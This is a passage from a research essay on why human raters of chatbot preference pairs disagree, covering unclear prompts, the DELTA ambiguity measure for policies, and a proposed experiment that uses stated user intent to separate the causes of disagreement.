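The raters judged answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, so they had a much better idea of what each query was for than a hired rater would. Their inconsistency is good evidence that labels can be unstable even when raters don't have to guess someone else's intent. It doesn't show how much of the disagreement between raters comes from this instability, because each person judged different pairs.

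Agreement rates from other studies can't fill this gap, because the rate at which raters change their own answers and the rate at which they disagree with each other have to come from the same pairs and raters. People changed their answers in 32% of the repeats, and Pitis and colleagues cite 35% disagreement between raters. The difference of 3 points would imply that hardly any disagreement is lasting. But raters of InstructGPT's responses disagreed only 27% of the time, which would make the difference negative, and a negative difference is impossible in Saravanan and colleagues' model.

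How consistently people repeat their judgments also depends on what they are asked. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated them again much later with the responses in the opposite order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Matching an exact rating is harder than choosing the same side, yet they did it about as often or more often. This may be partly because judging similarity doesn't require any idea of what a user wanted, but 24 judgments are too few to say much.

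### How an unclear prompt can make one person inconsistent

Unstable preferences and unclear prompts can overlap as explanations for disagreement. Someone who reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server" may think on Monday that it asks for a description and on Thursday, after working with a database, that it asks for a simulation. They would then choose a different response even though their standards hadn't changed.

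Suppose half the raters assume 90% of the time that the prompt asks for a description, the other half assume this 30% of the time, and everyone chooses the response that fits their current reading. Overall, 60% of choices favour the description, and two raters disagree 48% of the time. A rater who judges the same pair twice gives different answers 30% of the time on average. A developer with repeated judgments would conclude that rater inconsistency caused more than half of the disagreement, even though the prompt caused all of it.

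Ghafouri and colleagues include a content type for prompts where the right response depends on personal preference or on "situational factors not fully specified in the prompt". They assigned ten of the 44 exact repeats to this type and classified six of those ten as constructed preferences. In another of the 44 cases, a user asked for help writing a small story about chicken and dumplings and got advice on planning a cookbook. The same person gave this reply scores of 100 and 50, perhaps because they were unsure how much the story itself mattered.

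An unclear prompt can therefore produce any of the basic patterns, and so can a clear one:

| Pattern in the labels | With an unclear prompt | With a clear prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Raters change their answers | They think of a different reading each time | They are careless or have no firm view |
| Raters form stable camps | Each keeps to one reading | Their tastes or values differ |
| Raters declare no preference | They can't tell which response the user wanted | The responses seem equally good |

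Saravanan and colleagues accept this limit. They include stable differences in how people interpret a task among their hidden types, and they say that lasting disagreement need not reflect different values.

The limit matters for their proposed rule for responding to disagreement. If raters often have no preference, the rule is to gather more feedback or hold off on deciding. If raters' preferences differ in a lasting way, the rule is to personalise. Otherwise, it is to treat the disagreement as noise. If raters split into stable groups over a PostgreSQL prompt, the rule would lead to personalising, but asking the user would be better.

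Filtering by consistency has a similar weakness. Among other options, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding items on which most raters are inconsistent. That would remove meaningless ratings of greetings, but also prompts that the same person reads differently from day to day.

### Measuring ambiguity without preference labels

Another approach is to test how people understand a text without asking which response they prefer. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, do this for written policies. They consider a policy ambiguous if readers disagree about what it implies in concrete cases. Their measure, called DELTA, works as follows:

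1. The researchers collect several policies on one subject and a set of realistic cases.
2. For each policy and case, every reader answers two questions: does the policy permit this, and does it prohibit this?
3. An answer that the policy only permits the case scores 1, and an answer that it only prohibits the case scores 0. If a reader says it does both or neither, the score is 0.5.
4. If m is the average score for a case, disagreement on that case is 4 × m × (1 − m). This is 0 when every reader gives the same definite answer, and 1 when the average is 0.5.
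5. The policy's ambiguity is its average disagreement across all cases.

The disagreement score is the sum of two parts, one from readers who can't decide and one from readers who contradict one another. Suppose four of ten readers say a policy permits a case, four say the policy prohibits it, and two say it does neither. The average is 0.5, so the disagreement score is 1. The two undecided readers contribute 0.2, and conflict between readers contributes 0.8. If all ten were undecided, the score would also be 1, but all of it would come from indecision.

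To test the method, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on free speech, ranging from a commitment to truth to a strict ban on incitement, and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty people, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged how each policy applied to the cases. The researchers also ran a cheaper version in which a language model simulated 30 different readers.

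The simulated and human readers ranked the policies in moderately similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.48. With only 20 policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.76. Asking a language model directly to judge each policy's ambiguity worked much less well.

In another test, Dong and colleagues wrote ten policies that sounded vague but that simulated readers should apply the same way, and ten that sounded precise but relied on a disputed idea. DELTA correctly ranked all ten vague-sounding policies as less ambiguous than the precise-sounding ones. Language models that rated the wording directly put the policies in almost the opposite order. The researchers designed the test to expose this weakness, so it doesn't show how often such ratings fail, but it is a reason for caution about studies that ask a model to judge whether a prompt is ambiguous by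 reading it.

These tests don't show whether DELTA measures ambiguity or something else that divides readers. In the human experiment, a model partly reproduced people's disagreements, but some of those disagreements may be political. Two people can understand a ban on speech that creates "a hostile environment" in the same way and still disagree about whether a particular joke creates one, and DELTA by definition counts that disagreement as ambiguity.

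### From policies to prompts

For a prompt, the cases could be descriptions of possible responses. Readers would judge whether each one is what the user asked for, without choosing the best. Their judgments would separate disagreement about the request from disagreement about which response is better, which preference labels can't do. If six of ten readers say the user asked for a description and not a simulation in the PostgreSQL prompt, and the other four say the opposite, disagreement is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96 for each case. For the refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", everyone would presumably accept both poems as what the user asked for, so disagreement would be 0 even if readers were evenly split on which poem was better.

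The questions would need different wording, however, because a user usually wants only one of the many things a policy can permit. If every reader thought the PostgreSQL prompt permitted both a description and a simulation, they would all give both cases a score of 1, and the prompt would seem perfectly clear. A better question would be whether a response would give this user what they wanted, with "can't tell" as an option.

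Comparing prompts would also be difficult. Dong and colleagues stress that scores are comparable only when policies share cases and readers. Twenty speech policies can share a set of campus controversies, but a request for a database simulation and a request for a recipe have no cases in common. Each prompt would need its own cases, and its score would depend heavily on how well someone chose them. A prompt with two readings would get a low score if none of its cases exposed the second one.

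The method is also better suited to the narrow definition of underspecification than to the broad one. Readers may agree that a user wants an explanation of Schrödinger's cat but not know how much physics the user knows. Cases could cover this too, for example by describing an explanation that uses equations, but the number of such details to test has no obvious limit. And if every reader makes the same wrong assumption about the user, disagreement will be zero, as it would be with preference labels.

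### An experiment that would separate the causes

Changing what raters know might separate these causes, but closer analysis of the labels won't. Dong and colleagues describe an earlier workflow, Judgment Sieve, that adds context to reduce an individual's uncertainty and has people deliberate to reduce disagreement between them. Matching the remedy to the problem reduced both, whereas using one remedy for everything tended to reduce one and worsen the other.

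A similar experiment on preference pairs could work like this:

1. People who send prompts to a chatbot write down what they want before they see any response. They then choose between two responses.
2. Ten raters judge each pair from the prompt alone, and do so again one or two weeks later with the responses in the opposite order.
3. Half of these raters then read the author's statement and judge the pairs twice more. The other half judge them twice more without it, to show how much answers change with practice.
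4. Everyone uses the same form throughout, with separate options for "equally good" and "can't tell what the user wanted".

Raters have to label without the prompt author's statement first, because they can't forget it once they have read it. Using the same form with and without the statement avoids the main problem with Malaviya and colleagues' context experiment, where raters who saw the context also filled in a checklist. Statements from the people who wrote the prompts would replace invented contexts.

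If 60% of choices favour one response and the author's statement clearly favours one of them, each cause predicts a different result:

| Cause | Two raters disagree, prompt only | Same rater changes sides, prompt only | Two raters disagree, intent stated | Same rater changes sides, intent stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt, each rater keeps to one reading | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unclear prompt, readings change each time | 48% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
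| Lasting differences in taste | 48% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| No firm preference | 48% | 48% | 48% | 48% |

Real data would contain a mixture. Suppose that stating the intent lowered disagreement between raters from 40% to 28% and the rate at which raters reversed their own choices from 25% to 20%, while the comparison group stayed the same. Missing intent would account for 12 of the 40 points of disagreement, of which 5 would have looked like inconsistency and 7 like lasting differences between people.

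Comparing the raters' choices with the authors' own would provide a further check. If raters agreed with each other more after reading the statements but matched the authors no more often, they might only have been responding to the same words. Some authors should also judge their pairs twice. If they change their minds as often as people did in the memory experiment, we can't expect raters to match them every time.

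With 500 pairs, the experiment would need 20,000 judgments. At four minutes each and $14 an hour, the rate paid in the memory study, they would cost about $19,000. The experiment could measure the effect on average disagreement to within about 4 points, assuming that the change in disagreement has a standard deviation of 30 points across pairs.

Ten raters per pair would still be too few to show which prompts caused the disagreement. It may be simpler to have raters write a sentence about what they think the user wants before they see the responses. If half of them write "a description of PostgreSQL" and half write "a simulated terminal", researchers don't need to infer the two readings from the votes.
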